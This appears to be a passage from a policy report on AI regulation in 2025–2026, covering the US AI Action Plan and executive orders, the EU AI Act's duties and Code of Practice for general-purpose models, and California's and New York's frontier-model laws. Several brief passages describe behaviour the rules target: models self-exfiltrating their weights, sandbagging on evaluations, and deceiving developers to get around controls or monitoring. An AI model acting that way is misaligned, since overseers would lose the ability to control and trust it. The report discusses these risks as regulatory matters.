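The Action Plan's strictest proposal concerns biosecurity. Laboratories order custom DNA from commercial suppliers, and the worry is that AI could help someone design a pathogen and then order its parts. The plan would require every institution with federal research funding to use suppliers that screen both sequences and customers, and it calls for enforcement mechanisms instead of "voluntary attestation". The requirement would not cover privately funded laboratories. The plan also calls for suppliers to share data, since a customer rejected by one company can otherwise try another.

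The plan also uses federal funding against state AI laws. Congress had dropped a proposed moratorium on such laws earlier that month. The plan instead says that federal AI funding should not go to states with "burdensome" rules, but that the federal government should not interfere with "prudent" laws that do not unduly restrict innovation, without defining either word. Agencies with discretionary AI funds were to consider a state's regulatory climate and limit an award if the state's rules might make it less effective. The Federal Communications Commission was to examine whether state AI laws interfered with its own duties. The Federal Trade Commission, which enforces consumer protection law, was to revisit investigations and settlements from the Biden years that might burden AI innovation.

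The Action Plan recommends exporting American AI to allies and denying it to rivals. It proposes offering allies complete packages of chips, models, software and standards, on the grounds that they will otherwise buy from a competitor. To restrict rivals' access, it proposes tighter enforcement of export controls, possibly including chips that can verify their own location, and new controls on components of chipmaking machines. It also recommends that the US consider tariffs and other pressure on allies that undercut its controls by supplying the same goods. The two aims can conflict, because foreign buyers might pass American chips on to rivals.

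### The orders signed with the plan

Trump signed three executive orders the same day, and the Federal Register printed them on 28 July.

Executive Order 14318, *Accelerating Federal Permitting of Data Center Infrastructure* (2025), directs agencies to speed up environmental review, open federal land to data centres, and provide loans, grants or tax incentives for large projects. A data centre qualifies if it needs more than 100 megawatts of new power for AI and meets one of several further tests, such as a commitment of at least $500 million. The order also revokes Biden's January 2025 order on AI infrastructure.

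Under Executive Order 14320, *Promoting the Export of the American AI Technology Stack* (2025), groups of companies can propose export packages and compete for federal loans, guarantees and insurance. They must still obey export controls.

The third order comes closest to regulating the content of a model's output. Executive Order 14319, *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government* (2025), allows agencies to buy only language models that meet two principles. A model's answers must be truthful and acknowledge uncertainty, and its developer must not deliberately build partisan or ideological judgments into them unless the user prompts those judgments or can readily see them. A vendor can satisfy the second principle by disclosing documents such as the system prompt (the developer's standing instructions to the model). The order tells officials to avoid requiring disclosure of the model's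 weights where practicable. If an agency ends a contract for noncompliance, the vendor pays to remove the system.

The order says the government should hesitate to regulate AI models in the private marketplace, and a company that sells nothing to federal agencies can ignore it. But training a separate model for the government is expensive, so a purchasing condition could still affect what other customers get. The disclosure option reduces the pressure on vendors to change their models, since it lets them explain their choices instead.

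### The reasons and the replies

The administration's first reason is competition, chiefly with China. The plan describes a race in which whoever has the largest AI ecosystem will set global standards and gain the economic and military benefits. Carvao objects that public accountability and attention to long-term risks suffer when speed comes first. The plan does allow for national security testing, so the disagreement is mostly about whether testing should depend on the developer's consent. The race weakens the administration's case on that point, because a company under pressure to release before its rivals has the most reason to skip a voluntary test. After January 2025, the federal government could also no longer use the reporting duty to find out what such a company was training.

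The second reason is the harm of regulating too early. The plan says that AI is too important to "smother in bureaucracy at this early stage" and that the 2023 order "foreshadowed an onerous regulatory regime". This exaggerates the burden of the reporting duty itself, since at most about 15 companies would have filled in quarterly forms. But there was some basis for predicting heavier regulation. Mayer Brown expected the reports to inform further rules and thought they might lead to more licensing controls. Still, an official who fears premature rules has good reason to want the reports, which would help show whether rules were needed at all.

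The plan also quotes Vice President JD Vance, who told a summit in Paris in February 2025 that onerous regulation would "unfairly benefit incumbents". Large firms can spread the cost of lawyers and paperwork over more revenue than a start-up can. This is a serious objection to rules that cover small companies, such as the AI Act's duties on high-risk systems, but it hardly applies to Biden's threshold, which was high enough to exclude small firms.

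## August 2025: the EU's duties on general-purpose models begin

On 2 August 2025, the AI Act's rules for general-purpose models began to apply. Every provider of such a model now has to document it, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training data. Providers of models with systemic risk must also test them, reduce the risks, report serious incidents and protect the models from theft. Biden's reporting duty had required American developers to disclose some of the same information, but not to reduce the risks their tests revealed.

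### Which models are general-purpose

The Act defines a general-purpose model as one that displays "significant generality" and can competently perform a wide range of tasks. That definition is hard for a developer to apply, so the European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) add a rule of thumb. A model normally counts if it took more than 10^23 FLOP to train and can generate text or speech, or turn text into images or video. The draft guidelines had proposed 10^22, according to *EU Commission* (2025), a comparison of the two versions by the law firm Orrick. The Commission raised the figure because the smallest models among its examples came from academic groups and non-profits, and it did not consider those models representative of the ones the Act should cover.

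The new figure is still low, at a hundredth of the systemic-risk threshold. It is also only indicative, because the legal test is the range of tasks a model can perform. The rules don't cover a model that only transcribes speech, only plays chess or only forecasts the weather, even at 10^24 FLOP, but they would cover an unusually versatile model below 10^23.

The provider is whoever develops the model, or has it developed, and first supplies it in the EU under its own name, even for free. Supplying a model includes offering it for download, through a programming interface or inside a chatbot. It can also include purely internal use, if that use is essential to a product or service for others or affects people's rights in the EU. Under Article 54, a provider based outside the EU must appoint a representative there before supplying the model. A developer can avoid these duties by clearly excluding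 the EU from distribution. If another company then builds the model into a product and sells it in the EU, that company becomes the model's provider.

### The presumption of systemic risk

Under Article 51, a model has systemic risk if its capabilities match or exceed those of the most advanced models. The Act presumes this of any model trained with more than 10^25 FLOP. Article 52 gives the provider two weeks to notify the Commission after the model passes the threshold or the provider learns that it will. Companies have to reserve chips long before a large training run, so the Commission expects them to estimate the total compute before they start. A notification can therefore be due before the model exists. It must give the estimated compute to two significant figures and explain the method.

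In the same notification, the provider can argue that its model is an exception. The provider bears the burden of proof and would normally try to show, using actual or forecast benchmark scores, that the model is not among the most advanced. The Commission will not accept the argument that safeguards have made a model safe. In its view, such a model still poses systemic risks, and the safeguards are part of how the provider must manage them. All the duties apply while the Commission decides. If it accepts the argument, they end, but the provider must notify again if the facts change substantially.

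The Commission judges "most advanced" relative to current models rather than a fixed level, so a rebuttal gets easier every year for a model just above the threshold. The number of models over the threshold is growing quickly, so the Commission may have to deal with many rebuttals unless it raises the threshold.

The Commission can also designate a model below the threshold, on its own initiative or after an alert from the Act's scientific panel of independent experts. The provider can ask for a reassessment once six months have passed since designation, if it has new reasons. A company that fails to notify the Commission when required risks a fine as well as designation.

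### When a modifier becomes a provider

Many companies take someone else's model and train it further. Under the guidelines, a company that does this becomes the provider of the new version if the additional training uses more than a third of the original compute. For the earlier example of a 400-billion-parameter model trained with 3.6 × 10^25 FLOP, the limit is 1.2 × 10^25 FLOP, or training on another 5 trillion tokens. Ordinary fine-tuning uses far less compute. The Commission says that few modifications currently reach the limit and describes the rule as mainly forward-looking.

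A modifier that doesn't know the original compute and can't estimate it has to use a different limit, which for a model with systemic risk is a third of 10^25 FLOP, or about 3.3 × 10^24. In the example, that is little more than a quarter of what the company could have used if the original developer had disclosed its training compute.

Anyone who becomes a provider by modifying a model has to document only their own changes and the data they used for them. But if the original model had systemic risk, the Commission presumes that the modified model does too, and the new provider must notify the Commission and meet all the Article 55 duties.

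Compute is a poor measure of how a modification changes risk, because someone can strip the safeguards from a downloadable model with very little compute. Doing so would not make them a provider, so the original developer has to anticipate the problem. Under the Code of Practice, safeguards should be robust enough to withstand fine-tuning attacks.

### Article 53: the duties on every provider

The first duty is to keep technical documentation of how the provider trained and tested the model, and the AI Office and national authorities can request this documentation. The second is to give information about the model to firms that build it into their own products. A company that sells CV-sorting software based on someone else's model needs to know that model's limits to meet its own duties under the Act.

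The third duty is to have a policy for complying with EU copyright law. That law generally allows developers to copy lawfully accessible works for text and data mining unless the rightsholder has opted out. The policy must include a way to detect and respect these opt-outs.

The fourth is a public summary of the training data, using a template that the AI Office published on 24 July 2025. The six-page form covers the provider and the model, the sources of the data (public and private datasets, scraped websites, user data and synthetic data), and how the provider handled copyright opt-outs and removed illegal content.

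Providers were slow to publish summaries of their training content. Blankvoort, Pandit and Gahntz (2026), in *Quality Assessment of Public Summary of Training Content for GPAI models*, searched exhaustively for summaries published by 12 January 2026 and found five. None came from a major provider, although many major providers had released updated models by then. Some may have thought they had until 2027 to publish summaries for updates to older models. Still, the count suggests that this duty, though binding, had little effect while nobody could enforce it. It is the only duty in the list whose fulfilment outsiders can check.

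Providers of free and open-source models are exempt from the first two duties and from appointing a representative, unless the model has systemic risk. They still need a copyright policy and a data summary, because publishing a model's weights reveals little about its training data. Under the Commission's strict interpretation of "open-source", the licence must let anyone obtain, use, modify and redistribute the model, and the weights, the architecture and information on usage must be public. A research-only licence doesn't qualify, and neither does one that requires extra permission above a certain number of users, as Meta's Llama licences have done. The provider also loses the exemption if it makes money from access to the model, for example by offering it only on its own website with advertisements, but it may charge for optional support.

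### Article 55: the duties for systemic risk

Article 55 adds four duties:

- evaluate the model by state-of-the-art methods, including adversarial testing (red-teaming)
- assess and mitigate systemic risks at EU level
- track serious incidents and report them to the AI Office without undue delay
- protect the model and its physical infrastructure with adequate cybersecurity

These duties last for the model's whole lifecycle, which in the Commission's view begins with the main training run and includes every later version by the same provider. The Commission interprets "serious incident" to cover deaths, serious harm to health, property or the environment, disruption of critical infrastructure and breaches of fundamental rights. The term also covers serious security breaches, including theft of a model's weights and "self-exfiltration", in which a model copies its own weights out of the developer's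 control.

Article 55 does not specify how much testing is enough or how much risk is acceptable. Article 56 left these details to codes of practice, which the AI Office was to help draw up. Independent experts wrote the Code of Practice over three drafts, with comments from companies, researchers and civil society. They had planned to finish in May 2025, according to the law firm Paul Weiss, but the final version came out on 10 July, 23 days before the duties began to apply.

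### The Transparency and Copyright chapters

The Transparency chapter is the shortest and consists largely of a form. Signatories use it to record details of the model, including its architecture, training process, data and energy use, and keep it up to date. Some entries are for downstream firms, while others go to the AI Office or national authorities only on request.

Under the Copyright chapter, a signatory's web crawlers may not get around paywalls or other technical protections, and must avoid sites that courts or public authorities in the EU have identified as persistent commercial infringers. They must also follow robots.txt, the file that lists which parts of a website crawlers should not access. Signatories also take steps to stop their models from reproducing protected works, and name a contact for complaints from rightsholders.

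### One model through the Safety and Security chapter

The third chapter is relevant only to providers of models with systemic risk. *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models Safety and Security Chapter* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025) expands Article 55 into ten commitments.

Suppose a signatory plans to train the 400-billion-parameter model from the example above. It knows that the run will pass 10^25 FLOP, so it notifies the Commission. Within four weeks of notifying, and at least two weeks before release, it must finalise a safety and security framework, which explains how it manages systemic risk. It must give the AI Office an unredacted copy within five business days. In the framework, the company defines levels of risk, describes the safeguards each level requires, estimates when its models will reach the next level, and allocates responsibility. The company must review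 the framework at least once a year after release and record the reasons for every change.

During training, the company runs quick tests at points it has fixed in advance, for instance after a certain amount of compute. Before release it carries out a full assessment, which starts with identifying the risks. Every signatory must consider four:

- help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear attacks or accidents
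- loss of control, meaning that people can no longer reliably direct, modify or shut down the model
- help with large-scale, sophisticated cyberattacks
- harmful manipulation of large populations or important decision-makers

The company must also look for other risks. The Code's examples range from privacy to the concentration of power. For each risk it identifies, the company writes scenarios of how the harm could come about.

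The company then tests the model against these scenarios. The testers must try at least as hard to bring out dangerous abilities as a realistic attacker would. They must also guard against sandbagging, in which a model recognises a test and deliberately performs badly. The Code suggests allowing at least 20 business days for most evaluations. The company uses the results and other evidence to estimate how likely and severe each harm is, either in numbers or in a word such as "moderate".

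Independent external evaluators also test the model. They must not depend on the company financially, and the company must give them enough access, information, time and computing power. The company can skip external testing only if the model is no riskier than one it has already assessed, or if it searched early for evaluators, for example with a public call open for 20 business days, and failed to appoint anyone qualified. In the second case, it must treat the lack of external testing as an additional source of uncertainty.

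Next, the company uses the risk levels in its own framework to decide whether the risk is acceptable. These levels must be measurable and based on the model's capabilities, and at least one must be above what the model has reached. For cyberattacks, a company might set one level at helping a novice carry out known attacks and another at breaking into well-defended systems unaided. If the model falls just short of the second level in tests, and the company doesn't yet have the safeguards that level requires, the company must still add a safety margin for errors in the tests and for later improvements to the model. If the risk is unacceptable with that margin, the company must delay or restrict the release, add safeguards and repeat the assessment.

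Under a separate commitment on security, the company must protect the model's weights against its own staff, the model itself and outside criminals. The Code defines those criminals as a group comparable to ten experienced professionals with several months and up to €1 million to spend. A model is exempt from this commitment if it is less capable than some model that anyone can already download.

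The company must give the AI Office a model report by the day it releases the model. In the report, the company justifies its decision to release the model and says what would undermine that justification. It also provides the results of all relevant evaluations, at least five random samples of inputs and outputs from each, any available reports from external evaluators, and an outline of how it plans to develop the model over the next six months. If the AI Office believes the company is acting in good faith, the company can submit the full report up to 15 business days late, provided that it sends an interim version without delay. The company must generally update the report every six months for its most capable models, and before it releases any change that undermines the original justification.

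After release, the company monitors how people use the model and gives outside researchers free access, including to the version with the fewest safeguards. If something goes wrong, the deadline for the first report depends on the harm and runs from the day the company learns that its model was involved.

| Incident | First report due within |
|---|---|
| Serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure | 2 days |
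| Serious cybersecurity breach, including theft or self-exfiltration of weights | 5 days |
| Death | 10 days |
| Serious harm to health, property or the environment, or breach of fundamental rights | 15 days |

A reasonable suspicion that the model caused the harm is enough to trigger a report. The company then updates the report at least every four weeks and files a final report within 60 days of resolving the incident.

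The public sees much less than the AI Office. Signatories publish summaries of their frameworks and model reports only as far as needed to assess or reduce systemic risk.

### What signing does, and who signed

Signing the Code creates no new legal duties, and the Act binds a company whether or not it signs. The Commission and the AI Board, which represents the member states, have confirmed that following the Code is an adequate way to show compliance. It is not conclusive evidence of compliance, as the Code itself states, and only harmonised standards bring a presumption of conformity. Commentators sometimes overstate the benefit. *Regulating AI Agents* (2026), an academic article, wrongly attributes that presumption to the Code.

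Signing the Code still has considerable practical benefits. The Commission says it will focus on whether signatories follow the Code, and it may reduce a fine in recognition of commitments they have carried out. A company that doesn't sign must explain its own approach, for instance by comparing it with the Code point by point, and can expect more requests for information and access to its models.

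On 1 August 2025 the Commission announced that 26 companies were among the first to sign the Code, Euronews reported. The current list in the European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* has 21 full signatories. The best known are OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Amazon, IBM and Mistral AI. The others are Cohere, Aleph Alpha, Black Forest Labs, WRITER, ServiceNow, Pleias, Open Hippo, LINAGORA, Fastweb, Dweve, Domyn, Bria AI, Almawave and AI Studio Delta. The AI Office chairs a taskforce of signatories that works on applying the Code consistently.

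xAI signed only the Code's Safety and Security chapter, so it has to show another way that it meets the transparency and copyright duties. The company said that it supported AI safety, but that other parts of the Act and the Code would damage innovation and the copyright rules were overreach. Meta refused to sign. Its global affairs chief, Joel Kaplan, said in July 2025 that the Code created legal uncertainty for developers and went far beyond the Act. No Chinese developer has signed, although DeepSeek, Alibaba and others offer some of the most widely used downloadable models.

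### The grace periods

For models first released on or after 2 August 2025, the duties applied from the day of release, but the Commission could not demand information, order changes or impose fines until 2 August 2026. It could already designate models during that year, and it expected companies training or planning a model with systemic risk to notify it by mid-August 2025. It promised particular consideration for companies releasing their first such model. The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August 2026, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*.

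Providers of models already on the market before 2 August 2025 have until 2 August 2027 to comply. They don't have to retrain an old model, or make it unlearn data, if that is impossible or would be a disproportionate burden, but they must disclose and justify the gaps. The Commission treats every later version by the same provider as the same model, and says the 2027 deadline covers an older model throughout its lifecycle. A provider that keeps improving a model from early 2025 can thus apparently release new versions under the 2027 deadline, since only a new large training run clearly starts a new model.

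### How well company frameworks match the Code

Developers were publishing safety frameworks before the Code required them, many because of commitments they made in Seoul in 2024. By December 2025 twelve companies had published one, according to METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), a survey by a non-profit that tests frontier models. Mistral AI, which signed the whole Code, was not among them. This does not in itself breach the Code, since signatories can submit a framework to the AI Office without publishing it in full, but it limits what outside researchers can study.

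The earliest comparison, the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *Mapping Industry Practices to the EU AI Act’s GPAI Code of Practice*, used the Code's third draft. It collects passages relevant to each of the draft's safety measures from the safety frameworks and model documentation of more than a dozen companies, but explicitly does not judge compliance. The *Indicator Risk Analysis and Evaluation* (2025), from the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on AI risks, compares the final Code's measures with the policies of eight developers. It lists frameworks for Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI, and none for DeepSeek, Z.ai or Alibaba Cloud.

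The most detailed scores come from Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier AI Safety Frameworks*. They graded the twelve published frameworks on 65 weighted criteria, drawn mostly from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Anthropic scored highest with 34 per cent and Cohere lowest with 8 per cent, and the median was 18 per cent. A company that matched the best framework on each criterion would have scored 51 per cent.

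| Part of the framework | Median score | Best practices combined |
|---|---|---|
| Risk identification | 16% | 47% |
| Risk analysis and evaluation | 17% | 28% |
| Risk treatment (safeguards) | 21% | 54% |
| Risk governance | 20% | 75% |

The criteria are stricter than the Code in places, so a score of 18 per cent does not mean 18 per cent compliance. But the Code sets requirements in several of the areas where companies scored lowest. Signatories must define measurable levels of risk, yet every company scored below 25 per cent on defining how much risk it would tolerate, often using words such as "severe" with no way to measure them. Loss of control is one of the Code's four compulsory risks, but the frameworks mostly described research plans for it instead of safeguards. The Code also envisages a senior executive who monitors risk and does not also run research or products, but only Anthropic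 documented a comparable position.

Stelling and colleagues scored whether a company had made a commitment, not how good the commitment was, and a company may do more in practice than it promises in public. The scores are therefore better evidence of what outsiders can hold a company to than of how safely it works. The results on accountability to outsiders are poor. Most companies used phrases such as "may consider" for decisions as important as pausing development, and some weakened their commitments over time without a clear justification.

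Later assessments found progress, but the same gaps remained. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) calls the effectiveness of these frameworks uncertain, partly because few outsiders have checked whether companies follow them. By July 2026, with European and American deadlines close, five leading developers had published or updated fuller frameworks, according to the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026). Some of these still lacked numerical thresholds, independent audits or clarity about who makes the final decision. The timing suggests that the deadlines had some effect, but the index can't separate the EU's influence from that of new American state laws.

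### Objections to the Code

Critics complain that the Code is vague. Much of it depends on the word "appropriate", which the glossary defines as "suitable and necessary" for assessing or mitigating systemic risk. "State of the art" means something beyond current best practice, so a company has to do better than its peers without knowing by how much. The chapter's chairs, in a statement on artificialintelligenceact.eu, say they faced difficult trade-offs and legal constraints, and argue that the result is the best framework of its kind. The usual defence of the vagueness is that testing methods change too quickly to fix in a legal text. That is a good reason to leave test methods open, but a weaker reason to leave acceptable risk undefined. Other industries state the probability of disaster they will tolerate. A company could do the same without committing itself to any particular test, and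 the Code permits this but doesn't require it.

Meta objected that the Code adds burdens beyond the law. The Code's drafters say it is a guide to existing duties and imposes nothing new, and Meta's freedom not to sign supports them. But the Commission advises non-signatories to compare their measures with the Code, which makes the line between guidance and obligation less clear in practice. The costs of the Safety and Security chapter fall only on companies that can afford to train very large models. The smaller of these can submit shorter reports, and a model no riskier than an earlier one needs less testing. The Article 53 duties are more likely to burden small companies, since they start at 10^23 FLOP of training compute.

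A more serious problem is self-assessment. The company defines the levels of risk, runs most of the tests, chooses the outside evaluators and decides whether to release the model, all under commercial pressure to release it. It doesn't need the AI Office's approval first, and the AI Office may not receive the full model report until after the launch. Defenders of the Code can reply that the company has to put its reasoning in writing for a regulator, which since August 2026 has been able to test the model itself and order its withdrawal. How much this helps will depend on the AI Office's technical staff and on the supply of independent evaluators. The Commission acknowledged in its guidelines that the field of evaluation was still developing and that evaluators' methods might at first be inconsistent.

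## July to December 2025: US states legislate and Washington moves to stop them

### The ten-year moratorium

In May 2025 House Republicans added a ban on state AI regulation to President Trump's main budget bill, the One Big Beautiful Bill Act. It would have barred state and local governments for ten years from enforcing any law "limiting, restricting, or otherwise regulating" AI models, AI systems or automated decision systems in interstate commerce, according to the text quoted by the law firm DLA Piper. Shortly before the House passed the bill 215–214 on 22 May, its drafters exempted laws that impose criminal penalties, the privacy association IAPP reported. The ban covered both existing and new laws and put no federal rules in their place. Reason's *Senate Votes 99–1 To Remove AI Moratorium from 'Big, Beautiful Bill'* counted nearly 100 state AI laws in force and nearly 1,000 more on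 the way.

The Senate can pass a budget bill by simple majority under a procedure called reconciliation, but its Byrd Rule keeps out provisions that are mainly about something else. Senator Ted Cruz, who chairs the Commerce Committee, therefore made the ban a condition of $500 million in extra funding. Inside Privacy, a blog by the law firm Covington, explains that states would have had to observe a "temporary pause" to stay eligible for this money from the Broadband Equity, Access, and Deployment programme (BEAD), which pays for high-speed internet. The Senate parliamentarian, who advises on procedure, accepted this version.

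Cruz still couldn't find the votes. Legislators from all 50 states, 40 state attorneys general and 17 Republican governors opposed him. Axios (2025) reported that some Republican senators thought their own states had valuable AI laws and did not want to risk popular internet grants. Others feared deepfakes, job losses and an intrusion on states' rights, according to The Markup (2025). Marsha Blackburn of Tennessee worried about state laws on privacy and children's safety online. She agreed with Cruz on a five-year pause with exemptions, then abandoned the deal and joined the Democrat Maria Cantwell in proposing to delete the whole provision. The Senate voted 99 to 1 to delete it in the early hours of 1 July.

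Only Thom Tillis of North Carolina voted to keep the moratorium, so even Cruz voted to remove it. Fewer senators object to preemption itself than the 99-1 vote suggests. Cantwell herself said the result would let senators work together on a federal framework, according to the Senate Commerce Committee's *Senate Strikes AI Moratorium from Budget Reconciliation Bill in Overwhelming 99-1 Vote*. Brett Guthrie, who chairs the House Energy and Commerce Committee, promised to keep trying for preemption. Another attempt, through the annual defence bill, failed in early December, according to LAist.

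### California's SB 53

While Congress debated, California enacted the first state statute specifically on the safety of frontier models. Governor Gavin Newsom signed SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, on 29 September 2025, and it took effect on 1 January 2026. Newsom presented the law as a blueprint for other states, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *California’s SB 53*.

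Coverage depends on compute and revenue. Under the statute, which GovBuddy's *SB 53* reproduces, a "frontier developer" is anyone who has trained, or begun to train, a general-purpose model with more than 10^26 operations. The count includes fine-tuning, reinforcement learning and other material changes after the main run. If the main run takes 9 × 10^25 operations and the developer then uses another 2 × 10^25 for reinforcement learning, the model crosses the threshold. A company that lightly fine-tunes someone else's frontier model seems to fall outside the definition, because the company itself must have used, or intend to use, that much compute. The heaviest duties apply only to "large frontier developers", those that, together with their affiliates, had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous calendar year.

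The statute is about "catastrophic risk", a foreseeable and material risk that a model will materially contribute to a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or destroys more than $1 billion of property. In that incident, the model must do one of three things:

- give expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon
- carry out a cyberattack, or an act that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a human did it, with no meaningful human oversight
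- evade the control of its developer or user

The California definition is narrower than the list of risks in the EU's Code of Practice. Its second item does not seem to apply if criminals use a model to plan a ruinous cyberattack and direct it at every step, whereas the Code requires signatories to assess whether a model could help with cyberattacks, whether or not a person directs them. The definition also omits large-scale manipulation, which the Code requires signatories to assess, and excludes harm from information that people could easily find elsewhere.

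A large developer must publish a "frontier AI framework" that describes its approach to ten subjects, including its capability thresholds, its safeguards, its use of outside evaluators, the security of unreleased weights, and the risks of using its models internally. It must review the framework every year and publish any material change, with reasons, within 30 days. It must also comply with the framework or risk a state penalty. But the statute sets no thresholds and prescribes no specific safeguards, so developers have an incentive to reduce their legal risk by promising less. Publication puts some pressure on them to promise more, because customers, journalists and rival companies can read the framework.

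Developers must publish a transparency report by the day they release a new frontier model or a substantially modified version of one. Smaller developers need only give the release date, languages, types of output, intended uses and restrictions. Large developers must also summarize their catastrophic risk assessments and the results, and say how far third parties took part. A system card or model card can serve as the report if it contains this information. Companies may redact trade secrets and security details, but they must describe and justify what they removed and keep the unredacted versions for five years.

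Some of the information goes only to the state. Every three months, or on another reasonable schedule it chooses, a large developer sends California's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use of its models. This requirement covers unreleased models, such as one that a company uses for its own research.

Every frontier developer must report a "critical safety incident" to the same office within 15 days of discovering it. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, the developer has 24 hours to tell a suitable authority, such as the police. Theft of a model's weights and loss of control of a model count as incidents only if they result in death or bodily injury. But a developer must report a model that deceives it to get around controls or monitoring even if no one is hurt, provided the deception occurs outside a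 test designed to provoke it and shows materially increased catastrophic risk. The restriction to actual harm was a late amendment to the bill, according to an analysis by the California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee. It weakens the law, because a stolen model can do damage long after the theft. The Code of Practice calls for a report within five days of the theft itself.

The whistleblower rules protect employees whose job is to assess, manage or address the risk of such incidents. A developer may not stop or punish them for reporting a specific and substantial danger from a catastrophic risk, or a breach of the statute, to the state attorney general, a federal authority or a suitable person within the company. If an employee sues and shows that the report contributed to, say, a dismissal, the company must prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have dismissed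 the employee anyway. Large developers must also run an anonymous internal reporting channel and send monthly updates to anyone who uses it. The late amendments removed protection for contractors, and an engineer outside the safety team has to rely on California's general whistleblower law.

Under SB 53, only California's attorney general can seek penalties, of up to $1 million per violation. Legislators had cut the maximum from $10 million. A large developer is defined as one earning more than $500 million a year, so the maximum is less than 0.2 per cent of its revenue, compared with 3 per cent under the AI Act. The penalty clause covers only large developers, so a smaller one that breaks the law by not publishing a transparency report cannot be fined under it. Anthropic supported the bill. SB 53 also overrides city and county rules on the same subject. Congress had been unable to agree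 on a similar override of state rules.

### New York's RAISE Act

New York's legislature had passed a tougher bill, the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it in December 2025 but complained in a memorandum that it imposed broad duties "without adequate specificity" (Davis Wright Tremaine, *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers*, 2026). She had already agreed on amendments with the legislature, and she signed them on 27 March 2026. The amended Act takes effect on 1 January 2027.

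The changes removed the parts of the Act that went beyond disclosure. According to Cooley's *New York’s Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026), these were a ban on large developers deploying a frontier model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm, and a requirement for an annual independent audit. The maximum penalty fell from $10 million to $1 million for a first violation and from $30 million to $3 million for later ones. In place of the removed provisions, New York adopted California's compute and revenue thresholds, its definition of catastrophic risk, and its requirements for a framework and a transparency report, mostly word for word.

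| | California, SB 53 | New York, RAISE Act |
|---|---|---|
| Start date | 1 January 2026 | 1 January 2027 |
| Deadline for incident reports | 15 days from discovery | 72 hours from establishing the incident, or from learning enough to reasonably believe it happened |
| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million for the first violation, $3 million for each later one |
| Whistleblowers | Specific protection for safety staff | No specific protection |
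| Registration | None | Disclosure statement at least every two years, plus a share of the regulator's costs |
| Supervisor | Office of Emergency Services | New office in the Department of Financial Services |
| New duties by regulation | No general power | Office can consider further reporting and publication duties |
| Academic research | No exemption | Exempt at accredited New York universities |

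The registration duty has no Californian counterpart. Under the text published by the New York State Senate, a large developer may not develop, deploy or operate a frontier model in the state without a current disclosure statement. A privately held company must name everyone who owns 5 per cent or more of it. Failing to file can cost $1,000 a day. The office approves nothing about the model itself, so the duty is only a little like a licence.

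The office's power to make rules may matter more in the long run. New York's regulator can consider new reporting and publication requirements by itself, including more information after an incident, whereas California's legislature would have to amend SB 53 to add a duty. The Department of Financial Services already supervises banks' cybersecurity and, according to Cooley, is an active regulator. However, New York deleted the section that would have protected employees, contractors and officers who report problems, and a shorter deadline helps less if nobody inside the company feels safe doing so.

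By late November 2026, New York had opened its registration portal and its attorney general had announced an AI enforcement unit, according to the National Law Review's *New York RAISE Act*. OpenAI and Anthropic are among the companies that must register by 1 January 2027.

### Executive Order 14365, section by section

President Trump signed his order against state AI laws on 11 December 2025, days after an attempt to preempt them through the defence bill had failed. The Federal Register published it as *Ensuring a National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (2025). Trump makes three complaints in section 1: that 50 different regimes are hard to comply with, especially for start-ups; that some states make developers build ideological bias into their models; and that some state laws regulate conduct beyond the state's borders. On bias, he cites a Colorado law against algorithmic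 discrimination, which he says may force models to give false results. Section 2 sets a policy of US dominance in AI through a "minimally burdensome" national framework.

A leaked draft of the order had also attacked SB 53 by name and dismissed catastrophic risk as speculation, but the signed version does neither. Bullock thought this made action against SB 53 probable rather than virtually certain.

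Section 3 of the order gave the attorney general 30 days to set up an AI Litigation Task Force whose sole job is to challenge state AI laws. The Justice Department announced the task force in January 2026. One of the two main grounds the order suggests for these challenges is that existing federal regulations preempt state laws, but there are few such regulations on AI. Bullock adds that companies could have brought these cases themselves, and in December 2025 he knew of none that had.

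The other ground is the dormant commerce clause, a doctrine that courts derive from Congress's power over interstate commerce. It stops states from discriminating against out-of-state business, and sometimes from burdening interstate trade too heavily. In September 2025 the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz argued that bills such as RAISE impose too heavy a burden. It relied on *Pike v. Bruce Church* (1970), in which the Supreme Court said that an even-handed state law is invalid if its burden on commerce is "clearly excessive" compared with its local benefits. The firm reasoned that the bills' safety benefits are unlikely to materialise, so the burden must be excessive.

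Bullock replies that how much safety a law will bring is a policy judgment, which judges leave to legislatures. In *Pike* the Court struck down an Arizona rule about packing cantaloupes locally, but said expressly that the rule was not a safety law. In *National Pork Producers Council v. Ross* (2023) it upheld a California animal welfare law that had large effects on farmers in other states. Neither SB 53 nor RAISE favours local companies, and most of the burden of SB 53 falls on California's industry.

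The Harvard Law Review's *Executive Preemption and the Dormant Commerce Clause After Pataki and Paxton* adds that companies can now locate users and adjust their products state by state. New York lost *Pataki*, an early internet case, because websites could not tell where their visitors were, so obeying one state's law meant changing the site for everyone. The argument from better technology works well for a rule about what a chatbot may say to a child in Utah, but less well for frontier laws, because a developer trains one model and writes one safety framework for the whole country. But publishing a framework costs about the same whether people read it in one state or fifty, and under *Ross* an effect outside the state is not enough to invalidate a law.

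The federal government may not be the right plaintiff. According to an analysis on the legal site Mondaq, these cases have usually come from businesses, and occasionally states, that could show an economic injury. Whatever the outcome, a lawsuit can cost a state money and make other legislatures hesitate.

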